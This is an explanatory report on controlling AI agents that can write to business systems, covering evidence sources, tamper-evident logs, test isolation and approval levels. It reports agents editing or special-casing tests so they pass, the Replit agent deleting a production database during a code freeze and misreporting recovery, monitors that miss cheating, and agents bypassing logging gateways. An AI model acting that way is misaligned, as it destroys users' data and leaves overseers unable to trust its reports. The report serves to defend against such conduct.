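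Greenlight therefore moves human approval from the transaction to the rule. Bice describes this as taking people from "in" the loop to "on" it. His example is an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. A team can read a few dozen rules carefully, but not that many changes. However, a mistake in a rule affects every transaction the rule covers, and the team has only the model's draft and its own knowledge to help find the mistake. Delta Air Lines helped AWS develop Greenlight and still runs its agents under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*.

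A customer that relies on Greenlight may be getting the agent's platform, the gate and the proof from one company. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that customers in that position need independent ways to test whether the controls work.

For the billing fix, rules can enforce the limits on the size and date of credits, so no manager needs to check those limits 40 times. A rule could also refuse a credit when the delivery records show two orders, but only if somebody had already thought of customers who buy twice. Otherwise, the company's best chance of finding the three mistaken credits would be to have a person check the full list of 40 once against the delivery records.

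## Keeping records and test results out of the agent's control

A reviewer can find the three mistaken credits by comparing the credits with the delivery records, because the agent can't write or edit those records. If it could, the reviewer might only be comparing the agent's work with more of the agent's work. A company has the same problem when the clerk who sends its payments also keeps its ledger.

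Most of what a reviewer reads about the billing fix comes from systems the agent can write to. The agent may leave a false record because it made a mistake, followed a planted instruction, or took the quickest way to finish the task. The reviewer usually can't tell from the record which of these happened.

### Who can write each piece of evidence

| Evidence | Who can write it | How it can mislead | A better source |
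|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message | The agent | It describes what the agent meant to change | The comparison of old and new code that GitHub calculates |
| Ticket status | Anyone with permission to change it, often including the agent | "Done" may mean only that the agent stopped | A status that only the person who checked the work can set |
| Test results | Anyone who can edit the tests, their sample data or the workflow | The agent may have weakened a test | Tests run from a copy the agent can't edit |
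| Application logs | The billing program, whose code the agent edits | The agent may have removed the line that records an error | The database's own log |
| Dashboards | Anyone who can edit the charts or the code that supplies their figures | A chart of failed payments may omit one kind of failure | The payment processor's figures |
| The agent's report | The agent | It may present a guess as a result | The changed rows themselves |

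Permission lists may not show all of this access. An agent with no right to edit a dashboard can still change what the dashboard displays by changing the code that counts failed payments. Similarly, locking an application's log file doesn't stop the agent that maintains the application from changing what the application writes to it.

### What auditors accept as evidence

Financial auditors have long had to judge records kept by the people they are checking. PCAOB's *AS 1105* is the standard on evidence for audits of companies listed in the United States. (PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the firms that carry out those audits.) It gives several general rules about reliability:

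- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.
- Original documents are more reliable than copies or converted files, which depend on the controls over copying and converting them.
- A company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information work.

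The standard was written for companies, so how it applies to an agent depends on who is being checked. A log kept by the database team is internal evidence to an outside auditor, but external evidence to a colleague checking the agent, provided the agent can't write to it. A colleague who suspects the database team needs a different source.

Under the standard, auditors also can't rely on staff's answers alone to conclude whether a control works. An agent's closing summary is this kind of answer. Asking the agent to elaborate doesn't help much, because more of the same evidence can't make up for its poor quality. Even if the agent attaches 20 query results, it still chose and ran every query itself.

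Auditors can instead repeat a procedure independently, which they call reperformance. The agent's second search for duplicates wasn't independent because the agent was repeating its own work. A colleague who starts from the delivery records and writes his own query comes much closer to reperformance.

A newer paragraph of the standard covers evidence that comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through it. According to PCAOB (2025), the paragraph applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor has to find out where the company got the information and how it received, kept and processed it, and then test either whether the company modified the information or whether its controls over it work.

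Agents often create this situation. Suppose the agent downloads the courier's delivery records, removes the rows it considers irrelevant, and attaches a spreadsheet to the pull request. The records came from outside, but the agent chose which of them the reviewer would see. It would be safer for the reviewer to open the courier's website himself. If the courier's list and the agent's disagree, the standard calls for him to resolve the difference before relying on either.

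### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a service for writing, running and publishing software. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that on 17 July 2025 he accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and of lying about a unit test (a test of one small part of a program). In later posts he said the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

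According to his account for SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the data were real but the app was a demonstration.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July. His post, which NDTV reproduces, confirms that the agent "deleted data from the production database" and calls this unacceptable. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The company confirmed only part of Lemkin's story:

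| Claim | Lemkin's evidence | Replit's position |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Posts and screenshots | Masad confirmed it |
| Development and production shared one database | His own account | Masad announced that Replit would separate them |
| The agent wrongly said that nobody could restore the data | Screenshots, and his later recovery of the data | Masad said that backups existed and that the agent lacked the proper internal documentation |
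| The agent ignored a code freeze | He says he gave 11 warnings in capital letters | Masad acknowledged complaints about code freezes, but not this sequence of events |
| The agent invented data and reports, and lied about a test | Posts and screenshots | Masad's published remarks don't address it |

The Stack was sceptical, noting that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't check whether he asked for sample data at some point or what the agent reported about it, so the claim that the agent invented data remains an allegation.

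According to heise, the agent wrote that it had run a database command, `npm run db:push`, without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, this account of the motive was generated by a model afterwards. It also doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the command ran.

The false statement about recovery matters most here because Lemkin initially believed it. He asked the agent that had deleted the data whether it could be recovered, and that agent was his only source. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Masad's explanation suggests an uninformed guess more than a deliberate lie, but Lemkin could have lost the data either way.

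He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, and that he would have found the claim was wrong. He presumably meant the claim that the data was permanently lost, since Masad confirmed the deletion.

Replit's current documentation describes a separate production database and how to check which database an app uses. It lists checks worded as requests to the agent, including a read-only query for the newest rows, and explains how to open the production database directly. Opening it directly gives better evidence under the auditors' ranking than asking the agent.

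### Tests that an agent can edit

Passing tests are often the main reason a reviewer believes a fix works. Suppose a billing test checks that a customer who buys twice is charged for both purchases. The agent's fix cancels the second charge, so the test fails. The agent can then correct its fix or change the test to expect one charge, and the reviewer sees a passing test either way.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one task, a function should return 2 according to its description, but the altered test expects 3. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. No honest solution could pass, so the share of tasks a model passed was its cheating rate.

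ImpossibleBench used 349 tasks from real software repositories and 103 shorter programming problems, with tests altered so that a correct solution would fail. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks when one expected result was changed, and 54% when an added test contradicted an existing one. On the shorter problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%.

The researchers then varied the models' access to the tests in the repository tasks:

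| Access to the tests | Effect on cheating | Effect on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | The models could use every method | The starting point for comparison |
| Read only | Editing tests no longer worked, but other methods did | Performance stayed close to the starting point |
| Hidden | The rate fell almost to zero | Performance fell |

Removing write permission helps, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. A model that can read a test can write code that recognises it and returns the expected answer. Some models also wrote code that counted how often the test called a function and changed the answer on the second call, or that created an object that compared as equal to anything.

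How much making tests read-only helps depends on the model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, which accounted for over 79% of their cheating on the contradictory repository tasks. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods, so they had more ways left to cheat after losing write access.

An agent can't learn from tests it can't see, so a company could let it read one set while it works and hide another set for deciding whether to accept the result. The agent could also add tests, as long as someone else approved any change to the existing ones.

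On the shorter contradictory problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing their loosest prompt with their strictest. In the repository tasks, a stricter prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help in those tasks lowered the rate from 54% to 9%, though it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent that has to submit something may have more reason to falsify a result than one that can report a broken test.

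Checking the agent's transcript for cheating was less reliable than securing the tests. AI monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the shorter problems but only 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 followed a wrong test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and the monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation.

These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison of access levels is more useful than the individual rates, because code that merely recognises a test can pass it no matter which model wrote the code.

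Later work suggests that visible tests still overstate how well agents perform. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code, score on tests they can use while working and on a separate set they can't see. The agents pass the visible tests, but the gap between the two scores grows as the tasks become more complex. Some of that gap may come from agents misunderstanding a feature rather than trying to exploit a test. A reviewer who sees only the visible results would miss both kinds of failure.

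Protecting only the test files may not be enough. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists what an agent can change to alter the standard its work has to meet: tests, sample data, stored copies of correct output, expected values, and instructions to skip a test. An agent that can't edit the billing test could edit the sample data to remove the customer who bought twice. It could also alter the program that runs the tests, which the paper puts in a separate category.

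*Truthgate* (2026) notes that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. It uses the shorter ImpossibleBench problems to study what affects cheating and how to detect it, and checks the agents against a record they can't edit. The simplest equivalent for a company is to copy the agent's code into a clean environment and restore the original tests, sample data and settings before running the tests. Zhong and colleagues similarly undid any changes to the tests before scoring in their read-only condition.

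### Ticket trackers as records

A ticket records what somebody asked for, what others said about it and whether anyone considers it finished. An agent usually needs to add to that record but has little reason to rewrite it.

The status is the simplest part to protect. The agent could move the billing ticket to "Ready to check", and only the person who checked the 40 rows could move it to "Done". Jira lets administrators restrict who can make a particular status change. GitHub needs more care because it automatically closes an issue when someone merges a pull request into the main branch and the description contains a phrase such as "Fixes #12". If the agent writes that phrase, a colleague who approves the code might close the ticket without realising it, even if nobody has checked the rows.

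Editing the description can change what the manager appears to have authorised. Suppose she wrote, "Credit customers we charged twice for one order." The agent later changes this, perhaps only to make the ticket clearer, to "Credit customers with two identical charges," which matches its search. All 40 credits now fit the ticket, including the three mistaken ones.

The agent should therefore put its findings in a comment and leave the description unchanged. GitHub's Jira outputs for Agentic Workflows can let an agent edit a ticket, so a company should enable the edit output only if needed. Jira and GitHub keep a history of edits to the description. That helps an investigator, but a reviewer who reads only the current text won't know there was an earlier version.

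The agent shouldn't be able to delete objections that colleagues leave in comments, such as a warning that some of these customers may have bought twice. On GitHub, anyone with write access to the repository can delete other people's comments, and the timeline records the deletion but not the deleted text. Jira has separate permissions for deleting your own comments and deleting other people's, and a billing agent needs neither. It can correct a mistake in its own comment by adding another.

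### Logging outside the agent

The most useful place to log an agent's action is a point it must pass through to reach the shared system. GitHub's Agentic Workflows log at each boundary a request crosses. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether to allow each tool call and logs every decision. The agent has no credentials for the machine that runs the gateway, so even if it is misled, it can't edit the log or the rules.

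*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes that each log entry include the action the agent requested, the rules that applied, who approved it, the exact command that ran and what changed. The entry leaves out the model's reasoning and records the observed result instead of the agent's interpretation of it. If an agent issued a credit, for example, the log would hold the affected row before and after the change, so a reviewer wouldn't need the agent's assurance that the change worked.

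Structured entries are also easier to search. In a simulated investigation of a prompt injection, a text search for rule checks in an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the right field in the structured log returned only the relevant entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incident and the queries, so real investigators may see a smaller difference.

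The log then needs storage that the agent can't alter. A company can keep it under another account in append-only or write-once storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. This implements the NIST control for storing audit records on a different system. The program that writes the log should have permission to add entries but not to delete them or shorten their retention period.

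A company may be legally required to delete customer data, which complicates keeping permanent records. Kodathala encrypts the sensitive contents of each entry and clears them when necessary, but keeps the row so that an auditor can still see that the entry existed.

A separate account protects the log from the agent, but the billing company still controls that account. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log run in the same trust domain "does not, by itself, remove the operator from the trust model". If the company had a dispute with the payment processor, the processor would have no particular reason to trust a log that the company's administrators could replace.

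### Linking entries with a hash chain

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to old entries. Each entry carries a digest calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's digest. For entry number i with contents mᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Kodathala's gateway uses all three. Changing one entry changes its digest, which changes the next entry's digest, and so on to the end of the log.

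Suppose someone credits Harris $200 by mistake and later edits the log to make it $20. The digests here are invented:

| Entry | Original contents | Original digest | Altered contents | Recalculated digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit Adams $20 | 5b0e… | Credit Adams $20 | 5b0e… |
| 2 | Credit Harris $200 | a91c… | Credit Harris $20 | c3f8… |
| 3 | Credit Jones $20 | 77d4… | Credit Jones $20 | 19ab… |

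If the editor changes only the contents of entry 2, its stored digest no longer matches and an auditor can find the change. But the formula contains no secret, so an editor who can write to the whole log can recalculate the digests for entries 2 and 3 and store the new ones. The altered log is then a valid chain, so nobody can detect the change from the log alone.

A copy of the latest digest kept elsewhere makes the alteration detectable. If the company's auditor received 77d4… before the alteration, she will see that the log now ends in 19ab… instead. To hide the alteration, the editor would need to change her copy as well. If the log has grown since she received the digest, she compares her copy with the digest of entry 3 instead of the latest one.

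Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this difference by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. Using the chain alone, they detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those to the final entry because no later entry could reveal them. These tests evidently assumed that the attacker didn't recalculate the later digests. When they instead created an alternative history with its own valid chain, checking the chain detected none of the ten cases, while comparing the log with digests stored outside it detected all ten.

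The researchers store those digests on a public blockchain, one for every 100 entries, so that organisations that don't trust each other can check the same record. A company guarding against its own agent has cheaper options. The researchers say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for an internal audit. AWS CloudTrail also links its log files through a chain of digests, but its customers have to trust AWS.

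An attacker can still rewrite entries added since the digest was last copied. At one action a second, copying the digest after every 100 entries leaves up to 100 seconds of recent history unprotected. Copying it more often shortens that period. The extra work is small, and the full system took about 48 microseconds for a typical entry in the researchers' simulated workload, though each entry needed 512 bytes instead of 272.

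The outside digest shows that somebody altered the log, but the company needs a second copy of the entries to recover the original contents. A hash chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If the agent writes its own log entry, such as "40 duplicates confirmed", the chain proves only that nobody has changed those words since.

### Signed build provenance

After a colleague approves code, a build system turns it into the release that customers use. An agent that controls this step could add something after the approval. Provenance is a signed statement of how a release was built, from what source and by which system. The deployment program can use it to check where a release came from.

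SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used specification for this. SLSA's *Build* sets out three levels above having no protection at all:

| Level | What it requires | What it helps against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance that shows how someone built the package | Mistakes and missing documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
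| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

At level 1, the agent could write the statement itself. The higher levels make it harder for whoever requests a build to write the evidence about it. SignPath, a vendor of signing software, cites the requirement that provenance come from the build platform's control plane, which manages builds, and not from a tenant (a user of the platform). At level 3, SignPath keeps the signing key inaccessible to the environment that runs the user's build steps.

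This separation matters because a coding agent can often edit those build steps. If the steps could access the signing key, the agent could build one version of the billing program and sign a statement naming another. When the key is kept outside the build steps, the agent can request a build but can't choose what the platform records about it.

The billing company's deployment program could then deploy a release only if its provenance is signed by the platform and lists the commit the colleague approved. A release built on the agent's own machine would fail this check.

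### Finding changes that nobody logged

Hash chains and signatures protect the records a company has, but they don't reveal an action that was never recorded. If an action bypasses the recorder, the chain of other entries is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's aims.

Agents can bypass a gateway without trying to hide anything. Kodathala tested two agent programs that could use the gateway but still had built-in tools for commands, files and websites. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools instead, so the gateway had nothing to log. A company has to remove those tools or block their access to the shared system. Log entries can also disappear by accident, as when several of Jing's programs wrote to one log at once.

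Reconciliation can find the missing entries by comparing the log with an independent source. For each customer, the company can calculate:

unexplained change = amount owed now − (amount owed in the backup + new charges − payments − logged credits)

The charges and payments should come from the payment processor and the credits from the gate's log. Suppose Harris owed $40 in last night's backup, has no new charges or payments, and received one logged credit of $20. He should now owe $20. If the billing table shows he owes nothing, something reduced his bill by another $20 without going through the gate.

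For the 40 billing rows, the comparison might look like this:

| Source | Who writes it | Result | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate's log | The gate | 40 credits of $20, or $800 | What the agent did through the gate |
| Last night's backup and the processor's list | The backup service and the processor | Credits of $20 to 42 customers, or $840 | Two credits bypassed the gate |
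| Delivery records | The courier | Of the 40 customers in the log, 37 received one order and three received two | Three logged credits were wrong |

The two unlogged credits might have come from an agent using the billing application's own login. A reviewer can find them using the backup, but can't use it to identify the three mistaken credits, because those appear in both the log and the table. The delivery records show the three mistakes, but a reviewer who checks only the 40 logged customers will miss the two unlogged credits.

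The reviewer also has to compare the log and the billing table in both directions. The PCAOB distinguishes occurrence (whether recorded transactions took place) from completeness (whether every transaction is in the records). Checking the log against the table tests whether the 40 credits took place, and checking the table against the log tests whether there were others. A third comparison, starting from the processor's charges and the courier's deliveries, could find a customer who paid twice for one order and whom the agent missed.

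The comparison has to cover each customer's balance, not just the total. If the agent wrongly credits one customer $20 and adds $20 to another's bill, the total stays the same. Comparing balances also can't reveal actions that don't change them. Copying customers' addresses, for example, changes no rows, so the company would need the database's own query log to discover it.

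## How much write access an agent needs to be useful

A read-only agent can't issue a wrong credit or damage a log, but it also can't fix a billing bug, so somebody else has to make every change it recommends. A company grants write access to save that work, and has to decide which writes are worth the risk.

### What a company loses by withholding access

Suppose the agent can read the billing code but not change it. It finds the fault and describes a fix, but an engineer has to copy the fix into the repository, run the tests, paste any errors back into the conversation and try again. If she is pulled onto other work, the fix stays half finished. The agent can't test its own work, and Copilot has the same problem when it has to wait for someone to start its workflows.

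Tight limits can also block harmless work. Jing's sandbox wrongly refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks, and Gemini's Plan mode removes the command line, which an agent usually needs to run tests.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials or access 12% of the time and for approval 11% of the time. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and more write access wouldn't change that. These shares are approximate because a Claude model classified the reasons.

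Under a strict policy, an engineer who gets a request for access late in the day may paste in her own credential because that's quicker than creating a narrow one. The agent then has more access than a moderate policy would have given it.

People also tire of approving each step. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may be supervising differently rather than less. But interrupting only works when an agent goes wrong slowly, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

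Sometimes an agent needs to read more before it writes. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a system that pauses an agent before each write and looks up facts the agent is missing. Agents using it completed more tasks with the same number of writes or fewer, though each write took extra model calls. Seeing the delivery records would help the billing agent more than a broader database login would.

### What it loses by granting access

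The Cost Explorer outage and the PocketOS deletion both involved agents with more access than their tasks required. Most agent actions are far less dangerous. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, an agent making 500 calls a day would take four irreversible actions daily. The estimate also comes from a Claude model, which couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. If the estimate is roughly right, a company can allow most of an agent's calls and concentrate its checks on the rest.

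### Triage by the Kiro team

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Amazon's Kiro. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent took less than 14 minutes to post a diagnosis on the ticket, with its evidence and a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

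The agent carries out about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. Credentials issued for each session give it read-only access to the AWS accounts it investigates. It can post its findings and draft code changes without being asked, but a person has to review the changes. The team doesn't let it resolve tickets or change their severity. An engineer can ignore a diagnosis they disagree with, but a ticket the agent wrongly closed might get no further attention.

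This is the developer's own report, on the blog of the product that runs the agent. The 96.9% is also a share of calls, so it doesn't reflect how much damage each call could do. An agent that made 1,000 log queries and deleted one database would score 99.9%.

Some of the agent's less visible writes may matter most. The system stores engineers' corrections as lessons and gives them to every later session, and the agent edits documentation that has misled it. The process for collecting lessons once included raw ticket comments, so a misleading comment on one ticket could have affected investigations of unrelated incidents.

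LaunchDarkly, a software company, splits similar work among three agents that each have a narrow job and pass work to one another through Jira. This division limits what each agent can change only if each has its own credential.

### A laboratory agent with a fixed allowance

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe an agent that runs measurements on a chemistry instrument at the University of Toronto. A researcher approves a campaign once, setting its goal, the instrument method, the samples the agent may measure and the number of injections (each injection runs one sample through the instrument). She then switches the agent on in a separate step, and it chooses measurements without asking again. It can't approve a campaign, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

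The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One request came before the researcher had switched the agent on, and most of the others were duplicates or clashed with other use of the instrument. The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, and in that time it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

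The agent kept to its limit, but the researchers changed that limit outside the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving 20 injections, the researcher decided to have every sample measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface couldn't amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new limit directly into the campaign's record. People will probably bypass any control they can't adjust legitimately, as the engineer does when she pastes in her own credential.

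Liu and colleagues also measured how useful the agent was with different injection allowances, by replaying recorded results through a simulated instrument. The agent had to find the best of 28 samples. With one or two injections, none of six campaigns succeeded. With four, two of three did, and with eight or more, all 14 did. A larger allowance didn't always make the search faster. The agent usually found the best sample at about its seventh injection, but in the one campaign where it could measure all 28, it worked through them in order and found the best at the 21st. These results cover one model and one plate of samples, so another task might need a very different allowance.

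### Four levels of write access

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 production systems that ask for approval as the agent runs and found that most ask before every command or call. Codex is an exception because it can automatically approve operations inside its sandbox and ask only when one would cross the boundary.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, instead sort actions into five classes by whether anyone can undo them:

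- An action with no effect needs no approval.
- A restorable action also needs none, but the agent reports it afterwards.
- A compensable action, which a further step can put right at a known cost, needs approval or a budget agreed in advance.
- An action that is hard to recover from needs approval each time. This class includes all changes to access and credentials.
- An irreversible action, such as publishing something, is one that an agent may never take on its own authority.

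Besides asking whether a write can be reversed, a company should ask how far it reaches, whom it affects, and whether it alters a control or a record. For example, *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a service for running scientific computations. The service's agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions.

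These questions divide writes into four levels. An agent can add something without approval if nobody relies on it yet. It can also change something shared without approval if the system has saved the earlier state and no outsider will see the change before someone can undo it. It needs approval if the write affects customers, reaches the whole service or can't be fully reversed. It should never change the controls on its own work or the evidence that others use to check that work. A person with a different credential makes those changes.

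For the billing bug, the levels might be:

| Write | Can the company undo it? | Reach and effect on others | Control or record? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the fix to a new branch | Yes | One branch | No | Automatic |
| Comment on the ticket | A later comment can correct it | Colleagues who read it | Adds to a record | Automatic |
| Deploy to staging | Yes, by restoring the last version | Colleagues testing there | No | Automatic with undo |
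| Move the ticket to "Ready to check" | Yes | One colleague's list of work | Changes a record, with a history | Automatic with undo |
| Change an existing billing test | Yes | Everyone who relies on the test | Control | Approval first |
| Merge the fix into main | Mostly | Every engineer on the service | May include controls | Approval first |
| Credit 40 customers | Partly, since they may already have seen the credits | 40 customers | Record | Approval first |
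| Deploy to production | The code, but not charges made meanwhile | All customers | No | Approval first |
| Move the ticket to "Done" | Yes | Anyone waiting for the fix | Certifies the agent's own work | Never |
| Change branch rules, or delete logs or backups | Often not | Everyone | Both | Never |

People will disagree about some classifications. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with AI assistance. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Neither set of classifications is authoritative, so a company should use the stricter class until it has tested that the tool's action can be undone.

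Better classification may not reduce the number of approval prompts. The researchers replayed 1,209 harmless runs and compared their system with a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simple rule. Their system caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could analyse, while the simple rule caught 18. The whole difference in attacks caught came from treating web pages that an agent reads as a possible way to leak data.

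### Preparing the undo before the write

Deleted database rows can't be restored unless someone saved them first. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each tool into three parts. One saves what the undo will need, another makes the change, and the third reverses it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, would first copy its structure and rows. External emails and payments can't be reversed, so *CoAgent* handles them separately. L3M, from Eisenach and colleagues, similarly saves a file's old contents before a tool writes to it. It determines how reversible a tool is from the tool's possible effects, not from a label the tool supplies.

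Undoing an agent's edit can erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a whole file did so in all eight cases where a colleague had changed the file after the agent. They avoided this in a database by reversing a change only if the row still contained what the agent had written. If a colleague had since corrected Harris's balance, that correction would survive and a person would have to fix anything still wrong. Railway's delayed deletion avoids the problem by leaving the original in place.

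### When an approval is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the write is harmful, L is the loss if it is, d is the share of harmful writes that the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Write | p | L | d | Expected saving | Cost of review |
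|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to production | 0.2% | $50,000 | 60% | $60 | $15 |
| Credit one customer | 0.2% | $20 | 60% | 2.4 cents | $15 |
| Credit 40 customers, three of them wrongly | 7.5% for each credit | $20 for each credit | 60% | $36 for the list | $15 |

The company should review the release but not pay for a separate review of each $20 credit. Reviewing the list of 40 together is worthwhile if more than about 3% of the credits are wrong. The manager won't know the error rate beforehand, but she can estimate it by checking a few credits against the delivery records.

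The share of harmful changes a reviewer catches depends partly on what he sees. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a display built around the action's consequences. For the release, catching 45% of harmful changes is worth $45, and catching 75.8% is worth about $76. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and how that information was arranged may have made no difference.

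Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one harmful write in 500 will probably be less alert than the participants were. The fuller display also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, 14.2% instead of 8.3%, and a company should count the lost work as a drawback.

Waiting for a review also costs money. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a reviewer who has a chance a of answering in each period, so the expected wait is 1 ÷ a periods. If that chance is 25% each hour and each hour's delay costs $5, the expected wait is four hours, which adds $20. The review then costs $35, well below the $60 saving on the release but only just below the $36 saving on the list of credits.

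The simple rule treats each write separately, although later writes may build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for this. Let a now be the share of writes that nobody reviews, h the expected harm from an unreviewed write, and β the rate at which errors spread. If reviews catch every error, the expected cost per write is:

C(a) = (1 − a) × c + a × h × (1 + βa)

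When errors don't spread, β is zero, and the cheapest policy is to review everything if the harm h exceeds the review cost c, and nothing otherwise. When errors do spread and h is below c, the cheapest unreviewed share is (c − h) ÷ 2βh, up to a maximum of 1. In the source's example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the cheapest unreviewed share is 0.78, which leaves about a fifth of writes to review. With a $15 review and $5 of harm, that policy costs about $11.09 per write, compared with $11.40 for reviewing nothing. An error in estimating β could easily outweigh this 31-cent saving.

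### Rare losses are hard to estimate

Whether the review is worthwhile depends on the 0.2% chance in the release example, which a company is unlikely to know that precisely. If the true chance is 0.02%, the review saves $6, less than the $15 it costs. If it is 2%, the review saves $600.

The size of the loss can be even harder to judge. Suppose 99 of every 100 harmful writes cost $500 and the other costs $5 million. The average is about $50,000, but a company that has had 50 harmful writes has a 60% chance of never having seen a $5 million one. In that case, it would estimate the loss at $500, value the review at 60 cents and remove the review.

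The rule is therefore most reliable for frequent, minor mistakes, which a company can count. For a write that could destroy the business, it is better to ask how bad the worst outcome could be and whether anyone could reverse it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) takes this approach. It recommends that a person confirm every irreversible action on an instrument, and it gives no estimate of how often such actions go wrong.

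### Teams too small to separate duties

Suppose two founders run the billing company and only one can program. She assigns work to the agent and reviews what it does, but nobody checks her because her partner can't review code.

In a 2024 draft of its standard, GAO lets managers fit controls to an organisation's size and reserve approval at several levels for riskier transactions. For this company, the compensating controls might be:

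- The gate limits the agent's credits to $1,000 a day and holds them overnight, so that either founder can cancel them in the morning.
- The partner compares each day's credits with the payment processor's list and the delivery records. He needs read access but no programming.
- The founder approves releases on a phone that the agent can't reach.
- The partner alone holds the login that can delete backups.
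- An outside programmer reads the month's changes to the code that moves money.

A daily comparison works for credits because the company can usually correct a wrong one. It doesn't protect against a deleted database, because the partner would discover the loss only after it was permanent. A small team therefore needs a delay, a protected backup or prior approval for the few writes it can't reverse, and can rely on later checks for the rest.

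### Widening access as an agent builds a record

Some companies give an agent more authority as they see its work, as they would a new employee. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Azure Networking group did this with a system that repairs network faults. At first the system only recommended repairs, and 94% of its recommendations were accurate. The group then let it act alone on 12 categories of incident, and six months later on 47. It resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human intervention and caused no incidents in the two most serious classes. A companion paper, *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), reports that the system made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, and that customers noticed none of these repairs.

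These are an engineer's figures for his own employer's system, and the 96.6% covers only incidents of kinds the company had chosen for it. Malik advises starting with frequent, simple incidents because mistakes do little harm and evidence accumulates quickly. But this also means the agent's record comes from the work least likely to cause a disaster.

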